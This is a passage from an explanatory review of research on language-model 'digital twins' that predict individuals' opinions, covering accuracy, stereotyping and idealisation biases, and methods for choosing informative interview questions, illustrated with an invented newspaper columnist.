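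The researchers then invited the same people to join 19 new studies, and 1,784 joined at least one. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each participant, with the person's earlier answers in its prompt. For comparison, it also answered with only 14 demographic facts about the person and, separately, with no personal information.

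| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy measure gives credit for near misses. Giving the model a person's full record raised accuracy by 0.014 compared with giving it no personal information, which is less than a tenth of a point per answer on a seven-point scale. The gain over demographics was too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation improved more clearly, but a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to only about 4% of the variation between people. The correlation was above zero even without personal information because some studies showed participants different versions of a question.

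The correlations were higher for questions about reasoning and about people's dealings with technology, and lower for political questions and questions where one answer would make the person look better than another. A question about the columnist's view of a boiler ban is political, so the correlation for it may be even lower than 0.20.

### How accuracy can stay flat while correlation rises

These two measures can give conflicting results because accuracy depends on how far each prediction is from the person's answer, while correlation depends on whether the model puts people in the right order. In this invented example, four people rate a boiler ban from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly for). Ann and Dan have the same demographic profile, and Bea and Carl share another.

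| | Real answer | Twin built from demographics | Twin built from the full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bea | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Carl | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Dan | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Average error | | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy | | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correlation | | 0 | 0.95 |

The demographic twins don't distinguish Ann, who dislikes the ban, from Dan, who likes it. The full twins correctly place Ann and Bea below Carl and Dan, but they rate everyone one or two points too high. The errors in each set of twins add up to six points.

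One of the new studies had a real case almost as extreme when it asked people how much they felt a lack of control. The full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

The more useful measure depends on the purpose. A campaign that wants to find the most likely supporters of a ban needs to rank people in the right order, so the full twins would work well. It could also ask a few people for their real answers, find that the twins' answers are about 1.5 points too high, and subtract the difference. An assistant that writes to the government for Ann needs to know that she opposes the ban, but her full twin puts her at the midpoint.

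### Drift towards the stereotype

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to AI answers generated with less personal information than to the real people's answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a full twin's answer differed on average by 0.132 from the AI answer based on demographics alone, 0.175 from the one based on nothing personal, and 0.252 from the real person's. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins relied heavily on demographic stereotypes despite having hundreds of other answers to use.

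Good guessing could explain part of this. If a person's record says little about a question, the best single prediction is near the average for people like them, and a set of such predictions will vary less than real answers do. People's answers also vary from moment to moment in ways a model can't predict, so any twin's answers will differ somewhat from its person's. Reduced variety is therefore a fault if the twins are supposed to behave like a real population, but not necessarily if each is only supposed to give its person's most likely answer.

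*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, November 2026) makes the innocent explanation harder to accept. Suchecki and Florès used 14,000 respondents from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini a profile of each person, including their country and personal values, and asked for the person's answers to 15 attitude questions. They measured how much of the variation in the answers the profile could explain.

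The profile explained 19% of the variation in real people's answers, so a model that gave the average answer for each profile would show about 19% of the human variance. Instead, the variance due to the profile was 62% of the human level for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. The models exaggerated the differences between types of people and left out most of the differences between people of the same type. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, because the profile determines a model's answer far more than it determines a real person's.

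The models' answers correlated at 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the actual people. A statistical method trained on the human answers reached about 0.44 from the same profiles. That is the practical limit, so the models should be compared with 0.44 rather than with a perfect correlation of 1. They still fell well short of it.

The models seemed to rely on whichever item in the profile was closest in meaning to the question. Personal values accounted for over half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third in people's. When the researchers withheld the most influential item, the second most influential took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. In the same way, a model told that the columnist values individual freedom might predict that they oppose the boiler ban, a sugar tax and lower speed limits, when in fact the columnist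 has an asthmatic child and rather likes the ban.

Asking the model the same question repeatedly doesn't reproduce the individual differences that the profile misses. Variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the profile left unexplained. If the prompt doesn't mention the asthmatic child, rerunning it mostly produces the same answers for the free-market columnist.

This experiment used short profiles and two fairly cheap models, so it doesn't show whether the problem would be as severe if the models were given an interview. In the study of 1,052 Americans, richer material reduced reliance on the stereotype.

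### Twins that are too nice and know too much

Other errors were systematic. In the Columbia studies, the twins' answers expressed more belief that people are fair and trustworthy, more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts' answers did. The twins were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics, so a columnist with unusual opinions would be among the hardest people to predict.

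Researchers in St Petersburg found a similar bias when language models predicted people's questionnaire scores from interviews. They interviewed 645 people, who also completed questionnaires on personality, values, and moral and social attitudes, and had five models predict their scores on 38 measures. The models showed a consistent "idealisation effect", according to *Ученые СПбГУ выяснили, какие психологические особенности человека способен воспроизводить ИИ*, a Russian-language CNews report based on the university's announcement of the paper in *IEEE Access*. The models overestimated people's kindness and honesty, and underestimated their narcissism, willingness to manipulate others, psychopathic traits and materialism.

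Participants presumably tried to make a good impression on the interviewer, which could partly explain this. But the real scores were also self-reported, so people had admitted to these traits in the questionnaires. The models did better on characteristics that show up fairly directly in how people talk about themselves, such as religiosity and extraversion, than on hidden anxiety or ideas about justice. As in *HugAgent*, a shorter, more relevant selection of material sometimes worked better than a longer one. The announcement gives no accuracy figures, so the size of the bias is unclear.

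Twins can also be too well informed. When the Columbia team asked questions with correct answers, the twins tended to answer perfectly where people did not. They also missed some quirks of human choice. In a newly designed experiment, they didn't show the default effect, which is people's tendency to stay with whatever happens if they do nothing. Yet they showed it strongly in a famous published experiment. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the published result in training. If so, a twin's success on a well-known experiment is poor evidence of how it will do in a new situation.

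### Why these results look worse

On the social survey in the 1,052-person study, predictions from interviews closed half the gap between the modal baseline and retest agreement. In the Columbia studies, 500 answers did little to improve predictions. The studies differ in how they scored predictions, what they asked about, which models they used and how closely the questions resembled the input. These differences may explain the contrasting results, though researchers have tested some of these explanations better than others.

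Some of the contrast comes from differences in scoring. An earlier test of the Twin-2K-500 twins, on held-out questions from the original survey, reported 72% accuracy, or 88% of retest agreement. Average accuracy in the 19 new studies was no lower, at 74.8%. The earlier test had no demographic baseline, so it couldn't show how little of the score depended on the individual. The correlations above 0.8 for personality in the 1,052-person study also came from the easier comparison, across one person's traits.

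Scoring can't be the whole explanation, though. Kinzinger and Hartmann used the same two measures, and their best twins reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.59, about three times the Columbia correlation. Their test questions came from the same long-running survey as the answers in the prompt, and many were probably closely related to those answers.

Subject matter plays a part, since the interviews in the 1,052-person study improved predictions of survey answers but not of choices in games played for money. It is less convincing that the models were too weak. The Columbia team tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset, and a model trained specifically to predict human behaviour. None did better overall than ordinary GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off, which reached a correlation of 0.23. These tests don't include the strongest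 models of late 2026, which might predict better from the same record.

The topic swap in *HugAgent* is the most direct test of overlap between the input and the question, because accuracy collapsed even though the people and the model stayed the same. A broad thematic link between the two may not be enough to predict an individual's answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from Twin-2K-500 and found that twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average. The average effects would match equally well if we shuffled such twins' answers at random among the participants.

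Wang and colleagues suspected that the tasks had too little to do with the profiles, so they added a study of how Americans think the other party sees them, where a person's party is plainly relevant. The twins still provided little information about individuals. Newer models and richer profiles helped on some measures, but not reliably enough to reduce the number of people a researcher would need to survey.

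### Missing evidence or unused evidence

A poor prediction could mean that the record doesn't contain the answer, or that the model failed to find it. To investigate this, Peng and colleagues trained a standard statistical method on other participants' answers to each new question, which the twins didn't have. Even after training on 650 people, the method's correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins' correlation was about the same as the method's after training on 180 people, but their accuracy only matched the method's after training on about 75. This suggests that the 500 answers contained limited information about the new outcomes. It doesn't establish a firm upper limit, since a method with so many answers to consider and only 650 people to learn from may have missed some patterns.

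At least some of the failure comes from the model. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, asked a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, whether people in the same dataset would buy various products. Given a person's full record, it matched 57.3% of their answers in one session and 55.8% in a later one. The researchers then replaced the record with evidence from seven questions, about restraint in spending and taste for unusual brands, plus a rule for when each was relevant. Accuracy rose to 62.3% and 62.6%. Given the full record, larger models didn't reliably do better than the small one.

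The people and products in this test were new to the system, but it had learned which seven questions to use from 20 other people's purchases of similar items. A builder couldn't choose questions this way to predict answers to a question nobody had yet answered. The result was still far below the retest agreement of 85%.

An hour-long interview seems to lack the evidence needed to predict a person's choices in moral dilemmas. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had an AI interview 46 adults for about an hour, with ten open questions about their psychology and a few follow-ups. Participants then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, which put classic problems from moral psychology, such as how to divide money, into everyday settings. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of their choices with the interview and 39.2% without it, while the most common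 answer matched 40.7%. The sample is small, but the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points.

To find out why, Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 453 of the wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. In the other 15%, GPT-5 had overlooked or misread a relevant passage, or failed to combine several.

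An auditor who already knows the right answer might be biased by hindsight, so Opus 5.5 also read the transcripts without seeing any answers or predictions. It found relevant evidence in 52% of 782 cases, but it found an explicit statement about the kind of situation in the dilemma in only nine. Where there was evidence, the option the evidence favoured was the person's real choice 35% of the time. Someone who ignored the interview and always guessed the most common answer would have been right in 48% of the same cases. A second AI auditor, from another company, reached much the same conclusions, but no human checked either auditor's work.

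Su and colleagues think that people describe themselves in general terms that are relevant to a dilemma but don't settle it. Someone might say that they value both loyalty and honesty, which doesn't help predict whether they would report a friend who cheated. They suggest asking instead about past decisions that forced a similar trade-off, such as what the columnist did when their own boiler broke down. Four of their fixed questions partly did this, including one about a rule the person had broken, but predictions based on them were no more accurate.

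## How a system chooses what to ask

The hour-long interviews contained little that helped GPT-5 predict people's choices in moral dilemmas. A system that picks its own questions can try to avoid this problem by estimating, before it asks anything, how much the answer to each possible question would help it make the predictions it needs to make.

### Measuring what a question is worth

Adaptive questioning starts from a prior over the views the person might hold. The system then repeats four steps:

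1. It draws up candidate questions and predicts how the person would answer each one under each possible view.
2. It works out how far each question should reduce its uncertainty, and asks the best one.
3. It updates the prior. It multiplies the probability of each view by how likely the person's answer would be if that view were correct, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
4. It stops when none of the remaining questions promises much.

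The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible views. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. The information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

information gain = H(view) − Σ p(answer) × H(view, given that answer)

The system has to average over the answers because it doesn't yet know which one it will hear. The same quantity can also be calculated from the answers:

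information gain = H(answer) − Σ p(view) × H(answer, given that view)

In this second version, the first term measures how unpredictable the answer is, and the second term measures how unpredictable it would still be if the system already knew the person's view. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) trace the measure in *BED-LLM* to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed it in 1956 for choosing experiments. Using bisection to find a patient's risk limit was a special case, since asking about the midpoint always gains one bit.

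### Three reasons for a carbon tax

Suppose a model reads the forty columns and finds three possible reasons for the columnist's support of a carbon tax. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to efficiency (the wish to cut emissions wherever that is cheapest), 0.25 to fairness (the idea that polluters should pay), and 0.25 to distrust of regulators. The entropy of this distribution is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

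Asking "Do you support the tax?" would gain no information, because the columnist would say yes for any of the three reasons. A better question is "Should airlines also pay for what they emitted before the tax began?" Someone who cares about fairness would say yes, but neither of the other two reasons justifies charging for emissions that nobody can now prevent. A yes, which has a probability of 0.25, would therefore identify fairness as the reason. A no would leave efficiency with a probability of two thirds and distrust with one third, an entropy of 0.92 bits. The average entropy after the answer is 0.75 × 0.92, or 0.69 bits, so the question gains 0.81 bits.

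The question "Would you still want the tax if regulations could cut emissions as much for half the cost?" separates efficiency from the other two reasons. If the person says no, that points to efficiency and no more questions are needed. If they say yes, fairness and distrust remain equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of entropy. Each answer has a probability of one half, so the average entropy afterwards is 0.5 bits and the question provides 1 bit of information.

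People misunderstand questions and misreport their views, so suppose that one answer in ten is wrong. That adds 0.47 bits of noise to every answer, and the gains of these last two questions fall to 0.41 and 0.53 bits. If the columnist says they would still want the tax, the probability of efficiency drops only to 0.1, and fairness and distrust rise to 0.45 each. Repeating the question would now gain at most 0.21 bits, even if the columnist's errors were independent each time. The airline question would now gain 0.53 bits, so the model should ask it next.

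But the model's task is to predict what the columnist thinks of a boiler ban, and the columnist's reason for favouring the tax matters only because it helps with that prediction. Suppose that someone who favours the tax for efficiency or because they distrust regulators would oppose the ban, and that someone who cares about fairness would support it because it applies equally to every household. The model can then assign a 75% probability to the columnist opposing the ban before it asks anything.

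| Question | Bits about the reason | Same, if one answer in ten is wrong | Bits about the boiler view | Chance of then predicting the boiler view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you support the tax? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Should airlines pay for past emissions? | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 100% |
| Would you still want the tax if regulations were cheaper? | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 75% |

The last two columns assume accurate answers. The question that reveals most about the columnist's reason doesn't improve the prediction. Half the time the answer confirms opposition, which the model already expected, and half the time it leaves the model with a 50% chance of being right, so the overall chance stays at 75%. The airline question reveals less about the reason but makes the prediction about boilers certain. The designer of a system that maximises information gain therefore has to specify what the information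 should be about.

### What the columns contribute

In this example, the model can use the forty columns to rule out reasons that don't fit anything the columnist has written, but it still has to ask questions to find the real one. Without the columns, it might have had eight equally likely reasons to consider. That is 3 bits of uncertainty, which would take three yes-or-no questions to remove. With the columns, it needs one and a half questions on average, because the question about cheaper regulations settles the matter half the time and one more is enough otherwise.

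The prior can be wrong, though, if the model misreads the columns. If the columnist stresses efficiency because the newspaper's readers like economic arguments, 0.5 is too high. The model would then need more contrary answers before it rejected efficiency, and it might stop asking questions too early. Language models also tend to put too much weight on their top guesses. When Choudhury and colleagues had models list possible answers in a guessing game, the models were heavily overconfident about a few of them.

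The closest experiment to this arrangement uses past choices instead of prose. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed a model which flights a user had picked in five earlier rounds. The model could then ask about things like price and stops before it had to predict which of three new flights the user would choose.

Dong and colleagues also use a different rule for stopping. Their system calculates how well its decision should turn out if it acts now and if it asks one more question first. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user. The airline question raises expected accuracy by 25 percentage points, while the question about cheaper regulations doesn't raise it at all. A question's value also depends on the stakes. The researchers scored a correct guess of an animal at 1 and a correct medical diagnosis at 10, so a question that raised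 the chance of success equally in both tasks was worth ten times as much in the diagnosis.

This rule did as well as or better than the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, which covered guessing games, diagnosis, flights and online shopping. The researchers set the penalty for asking a question themselves in each condition, so the results don't show how many questions a real person would put up with. The rule also looks only one question ahead. A system using it would never ask about cheaper regulations, even if that question made the next one much more useful.

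### GATE: real people and simple prompting

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of questioning by a language model, the GATE experiments, which used none of these calculations. The researchers simply told GPT-4 to ask informative questions. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the respondents were 388 real people, whose judgements the model then had to predict.

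The study covered three subjects: which online articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept as valid. Each person spent five minutes on one method. GPT-4 asked open questions in one method, asked yes-or-no questions in another, and invented borderline cases for the person to judge in a third. In a fourth, people wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted. For the articles, some people instead labelled examples from a large collection, chosen either at random or to cover different topics.

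The main measure was how much each method raised the probability that GPT-4 gave to a person's actual answers, compared with GPT-4 knowing nothing about that person. Questioning beat the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three subjects, though the difference on stealing bread could have been due to chance. For the articles, questioning also beat labelled examples, and open questions did so by the widest margin. People generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing the paragraph, and often found it less demanding.

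On email addresses, the paragraphs made the predictions slightly worse than no information. This may have been noise, but some people had written rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". People who write a paragraph in advance don't see concrete cases, which can show them that their rule is too narrow.

These results came from real respondents, so they are some evidence about questioning people. But only 20 to 30 people used each method on each subject, so many of the differences are uncertain. The paragraphs were also short and written on request, so they are more like the self-descriptions that did badly in the 1,052-person study than like a columnist's archive.

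### BED-LLM: calculating the gain

Choudhury and colleagues tested whether a model asks better questions when a program calculates the information gain for it. Their main test was 20 Questions, a game in which the model has to identify a secret animal, celebrity or object with up to 20 yes-or-no questions.

At each turn, the model proposes a varied set of possible answers. It discards any that conflict with the replies so far and gives the rest equal weight, which counters its tendency to favour a few. It then suggests questions. For each question and each remaining possibility, the program reads the probability that the model gives to "yes", and it uses these probabilities to calculate the gain.

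Six models played, with 100 secrets in each category. On average the method raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over telling the model to ask a good question. The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. These are the success rates for GPT-4o, a 2024 model:

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to ask an informative question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
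| Picked from the program's candidates by its own judgement | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Information gain, without discarding contradicted guesses | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Most unpredictable answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Full method | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Calculating the gain helped little when the model kept possibilities that earlier replies had ruled out. In two of the three categories, the model did worse this way than without the calculation.

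Choosing the question with the most unpredictable answer leaves out the second term of the formula. Choudhury and colleagues explain the problem with the example of a system for learning someone's taste in films. The system can't predict the person's favourite ice cream, so this method would score a question about ice cream highly. But the answer would be just as unpredictable if the person's taste in films were fully known, so it provides no information about that taste. The full formula gives the question a gain of zero.

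A second test was closer to learning a person's opinions. The model asked a film-goer five multiple-choice questions to learn their tastes, then recommended ten films. Each of the 200 film-goers was played by a model, based on a paragraph that the questioner never saw. The full method led to higher-rated recommendations, but its advantage was smaller than in the guessing game, and was clearest when the questioner and the film-goer were different kinds of model. Choosing the question with the most unpredictable answer gave no improvement over simple prompting.

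Every respondent in these tests was a language model. This hardly matters for 20 Questions, where the answers are facts about giraffes or Elvis Presley. In the film test, a model answered the questions from the paragraph and then rated the recommendations against it. This shows that the method can recover a paragraph of preferences from a respondent who sticks to it, but a person might not know what they like or might change their mind between questions. In the GATE study, Li and colleagues tried replacing people with simulated characters. The characters resembled people well on articles and email addresses but not on the moral question, so results from simulated respondents are probably weakest on subjects like a boiler ban.

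### VISTA: choosing questions for what they predict

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem in the boiler example. Its system chooses the question it expects to be most informative about the answers it has to predict, rather than about the person's values in general.

The system represents each person by 32 numbers and an uncertainty estimate for each. It learned how people's answers are related from 3,956 American and British participants in the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes. For a new person, it considers 64 possible versions of them that are consistent with their answers so far. It then chooses the question whose answer would most help it predict the target answers across those versions. It stops when the benefit of the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the first question's benefit.

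Xu and colleagues tested this on 848 other participants. The system could choose from about 131 questions per person and had to predict eight answers it hadn't seen. Asking one question gave 43.5% of the improvement that all of a person's answers would have given, and asking two gave 70.1%. The system stopped after 8.1 questions on average, when it had reached 93.5% of the improvement. A standard adaptive test, which places everyone on a single scale, never reached more than about 42% of the improvement, and at its best stopping point it was 1.65 percentage points less accurate than the system.

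The results were weaker on PRIMEX, the survey of 858 Americans that included written explanations. The system stopped after about a quarter of the 33 available questions and kept 62.5% of the improvement. The standard test did about as well. In a third dataset, of simulated people with invented food tastes, the standard test stopped sooner and kept nearly as much of its improvement.

Eight well-chosen questions can replace a long questionnaire, but on these subjects even the long questionnaire improved predictions about individuals only slightly. With all of a person's other World Values Survey answers, the system correctly predicted 78.9% of the answers it hadn't seen, compared with 72.7% when it knew nothing about the person. Xu and colleagues also used the 32 numbers to adjust a small language model, Llama 3, to answer as the person would. Even with all the person's answers, the adjusted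 model was right only 64.9% of the time, while always choosing the most common answer would have been right about 73% of the time.

The survey answers came from real people, which makes this better evidence than the film test. But the program looked up the answers to its eight questions in a much longer survey that people had already taken. The study therefore can't show whether they would answer the same way if a system questioned them live and jumped from religion to immigration to science. The system could also choose only from questions in that survey.

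### Possibilities the system hasn't considered

All these calculations depend on the list of possible views. Suppose the columnist supports the carbon tax because it would survive a change of government, since governments rarely give up revenue. The columns never mention this reason, and it isn't one of the model's three. The columnist would still want the tax when asked about cheaper regulations, because the next government could repeal the regulations, and would answer no to the question about airlines' past emissions.

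Only distrust of regulators fits both answers. If the model assumes that answers are accurate, it now gives that reason a probability of 1 and stops after two well-chosen questions. It predicts that the columnist will oppose the boiler ban. But the columnist rather likes the ban, because no later government will put the old boilers back.

Allowing for mistakes helps only a little. If one answer in ten is wrong, the model gives distrust a 75% probability, and more questions of the same kind would raise it. The model could set aside a 10% chance for "some other reason", but it can't predict how someone with an unknown reason would answer. If it treats those answers as coin tosses, "some other reason" is still at 10% after both questions. It also can't select a question to reveal the missing reason, because that would require predicting the answer.

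The same thing can happen on a smaller scale in conversation. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) gave simulated users preferences that they would reveal only if asked. One user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then formal or casual dining, then dietary restrictions, and so learned on its third question that the user avoided spicy food. Qwen2.5-7B also started with cuisine, but then asked about regions of India, dishes from Maharashtra and festivals. Each question followed sensibly from the last answer, but the model didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question.

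The full benchmark covered four small models, all now old. In the part with requests like this one, each model could ask up to ten questions. When users had three hidden preferences, all four models satisfied them about 90% of the time on medical topics but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping. The models missed some preferences, but more often they learned of a preference and then neglected it later in the conversation or only partly followed it in their answers, which better questions wouldn't fix.

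GPT-4o played all the users and also judged the results. Each user had a short, fixed list of preferences and answered truthfully. The figures therefore measure whether a model can uncover a list that exists, but not what it would do with a person who has no settled preference about spice, or who mentions one only after seeing the menu.

### Open questions

The system could ask for the columnist's missing reason directly: "Why do you support the tax?" An open question like this can yield more than one bit of information, which is the most a yes-or-no question can yield. If the columnist simply replied "because it's cheapest" or "because polluters should pay", that one answer would remove all 1.5 bits of uncertainty.

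A program can't easily calculate the gain in advance. Two people can give the same reason in completely different words, so the unpredictability of a model's wording is a poor guide to its uncertainty about the reason. Choudhury and colleagues therefore restrict their system to multiple-choice questions, and Dong and colleagues do much the same. These methods measure information the most carefully, but they are also the least able to learn about a possibility that isn't on their list.

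De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, object that bits are the wrong measure for many interviews. A recruiter could gain the same one bit by asking whether a candidate prefers tea to coffee as by asking whether they would relocate. A checklist would also miss that a candidate had worked at NASA, which no recruiter would think to ask about but which might change the rest of the interview.

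If bits don't determine what is worth pursuing, the model has to use its own judgement, and models differ. De Lima and Yang had 11 models steer simulated interviews about controversial issues, choosing which of seven possible views to ask about at each of 100 steps. With the same instructions and selection rule, Phi-4-mini covered 23 topics on average and a mid-sized Qwen model covered 45. Several of the larger models learned to avoid points the respondent had already confirmed, but mostly when their instructions said that repetition was less valuable. The respondent was a random number generator that confirmed half of the views, so the experiment shows how an interviewer's tendencies can shape an interview but not which model would learn most from a person.

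There is better evidence from real people that following up on free answers turns up things that fixed questions miss. Deng and colleagues also counted the distinct customer needs that came up in their interviews about windows and doors, such as confidence in the installers. For this comparison they added a third group, interviewed by professionals who could follow up as the AI did. The researchers spent about $5,000 on each type:

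| Type of interview | People interviewed | Distinct needs | Needs found only this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interviewer | 139 | 238 | 52 |
| Fixed questions | 154 | 188 | 7 |
| Human interviewer | 24 | 109 | 3 |

Much of the AI's lead over the human interviewers came from its lower cost, since a human-led interview cost about five times as much. Samples of 24 interviews yielded about 112 needs with the AI, 109 with human interviewers and 76 with fixed questions. The comparison with human interviewers is less reliable because the researchers recruited those participants separately instead of assigning them at random. People also sounded more positive and animated when they talked to a human. A language model extracted the needs and a program grouped similar ones, so the totals depend on how finely the program divided them.

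The same follow-up questions did not help digital twins predict how individual homeowners would react to advertisements. These results are compatible because the two tasks need different information. A company wants to know every need that anyone has, so one person's unusual remark is useful. But a twin has to predict what one person will say about one advertisement, and most answers to follow-up questions are irrelevant to that.

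A system could combine both kinds of question. It could start with an open one, add any new reasons to its list, and then use information gain to choose questions that distinguish between the reasons. For the columnist, that would mean asking why they support the tax before asking about airlines. The open question would need to come first, because a question that names a reason can suggest it to the person. None of these experiments tested that combination on people.

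### Training a model to interview

The methods so far either prompt a model to ask good questions or do the calculation for it. In *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, the essayist Gwern Branwen proposes training the model to ask good questions instead. Branwen doubts that prompting is enough, because a model's training data contains few examples of efficient interviews and the model may imitate a stereotypical psychoanalyst. The success rates in 20 Questions support this doubt, at least for older models.

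The proposal starts with a large set of personality tests in which the same people answered many questions. A model learns to predict their answers and to guess which person it is reading about. For each person, a program searches for the order of questions that lets the model identify them fastest. It tries every question the person answered, keeps the one that most raises the probability the model assigns to the right person, and repeats. The model then trains on the resulting sequences as examples of efficient interviews.

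A model trained this way would still be limited to the questions in the tests. To remove that limit, Branwen suggests creating perhaps 10,000 simulated people, asking them questions of any kind, and searching their answers for efficient sequences of questions in the same way. If no question appears twice in the new training data, the model has to learn to generate its own questions.

Branwen reports no experiment, and there are two reasons to doubt the proposal. The first is that a question that identifies someone need not reveal what they think. The name of the columnist's first pet would identify them very quickly without revealing their views on boilers. Branwen expects that locating a person among all the others will also predict their other answers, but this is more plausible for a personality test than for a program that can ask anything. The program could avoid this problem by scoring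 questions on how well they predict later answers, as VISTA does. The second problem is harder to fix. The simulated people can only have views that the model can generate, so a model trained on them might become very good at interviewing similar people but never ask the columnist about a change of government.

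## What people add when they are asked

A model's description of someone can be consistent with everything they have written and still seem wrong to them. Researchers can find such errors by showing people what a model has inferred about them. They can also ask people about things their writing and ordinary explanations leave out.

### Researchers check their own profiles

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) introduces MyScholarQA, a research assistant that searches the scientific literature and writes reports tailored to its user. It first reads papers the user has chosen and infers what the user knows, how they do research, how they write, whom they write for and what positions they hold. Each inference cites passages from the papers, and the user can edit it or switch it off. When the user asks a question, the system proposes ways to adapt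 the report, such as adding a section on how to measure results.

The researchers first tested the system on simulated users, each made from one scientist's conference papers. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model they chose for the profiles, 97% of the inferences were consistent with the papers they cited. They then had 21 computer scientists use the system while thinking aloud in 90-minute interviews. The participants spent about half of that time on the profiles. They made 1,044 judgements about the profile inferences, the proposed adaptations and the way the reports carried them out, and were satisfied with 73% of what they saw.

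The complaints about profiles fell into nine types:

| What was wrong with the inference | Share of complaints about profiles |
|---|---|
| It used terms or details that didn't fit the person's field | 27.6% |
| It applied something true of only some papers to the whole person | 17.9% |
| It presented a convention of the field as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| It drew a false contrast ("you are X, not Y", when the person is Y) | 12.2% |
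| It was true of the papers but unimportant to the person | 8.3% |
| It put something too strongly, such as "you are a deep expert" | 7.1% |
| It had the wrong tone or style | 5.8% |
| It was unlikely to be true of anyone | 5.1% |
| It contradicted or repeated another inference | 3.2% |

More papers might have prevented some of these errors. Each participant supplied only five, and a model that had read fifty could see that a method appears in just two of them. It could also learn from other people's papers that everyone in the field lists their contributions. But it is hard to tell from papers which of their features matter to the author. The columnist might mention household bills in every column because the editor insists on it, and a model would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the columnist cares most about bills.

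Participants could choose papers by other people that had inspired them, that they wished they had written or that were relevant to a current project, so the model may have attributed other people's habits to them. The study therefore can't show how many errors would remain in a profile based only on a person's own writing.

Balepur and colleagues also tested whether automated judges could have found these problems without the interviews. They matched each output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked, so a judge that always answered "satisfied" would be right two thirds of the time. Four language models saw the same papers and outputs as the users, along with six worked examples, and none did significantly better than always answering "satisfied". Changing the number of examples and removing the definitions of the errors didn't help. A judge trained on many more real reactions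 might do better, as Balepur and colleagues acknowledge, but someone would have to collect those reactions from users first.

The papers contained more than some people expected. In a pilot study with five other users, one said the profile captured "exactly what I have in mind but haven't expressed". Many users also preferred correcting a profile to answering follow-up questions, because with questions they would have to explain their needs again for every new query. A draft based on someone's writing can therefore shorten the questioning, but people may also accept a plausible sentence they would never have come up with themselves.

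### Drawing knowledge out of experts

The builders of expert systems, programs that gave specialist advice by applying many if-then rules, had a similar problem decades earlier. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter from a book on the medical system MYCIN, lists human experts, textbooks, databases and the builders' own experience as possible sources of knowledge, but concentrates on the experts. Manuals alone weren't enough. PUFF, a program that interpreted lung-function tests, had 55 rules that no medical textbook of the time recorded. Its builders worked intensively with a lung specialist to extract and refine them.

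Even rules that came from experts left a lot out. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* points out that MYCIN's rules link findings to diagnoses but don't contain the deeper understanding of disease behind those links. Anyone changing a rule needs that understanding to know what the change will affect. A model needs the columnist's reasons for the same purpose.

Watching an expert at work can also leave their reasoning unclear. *Modeling Expertise*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, gives the example of a technician who sees three warnings on an instrument panel, then checks the power supply, swaps a board and resets a gauge. A trainee could conclude that each warning calls for one of the actions, that only this combination of warnings calls for them, or that the technician inferred a particular kind of fault from the combination. All three explanations fit what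 the trainee saw, but they can lead to different actions when one of the warnings changes.

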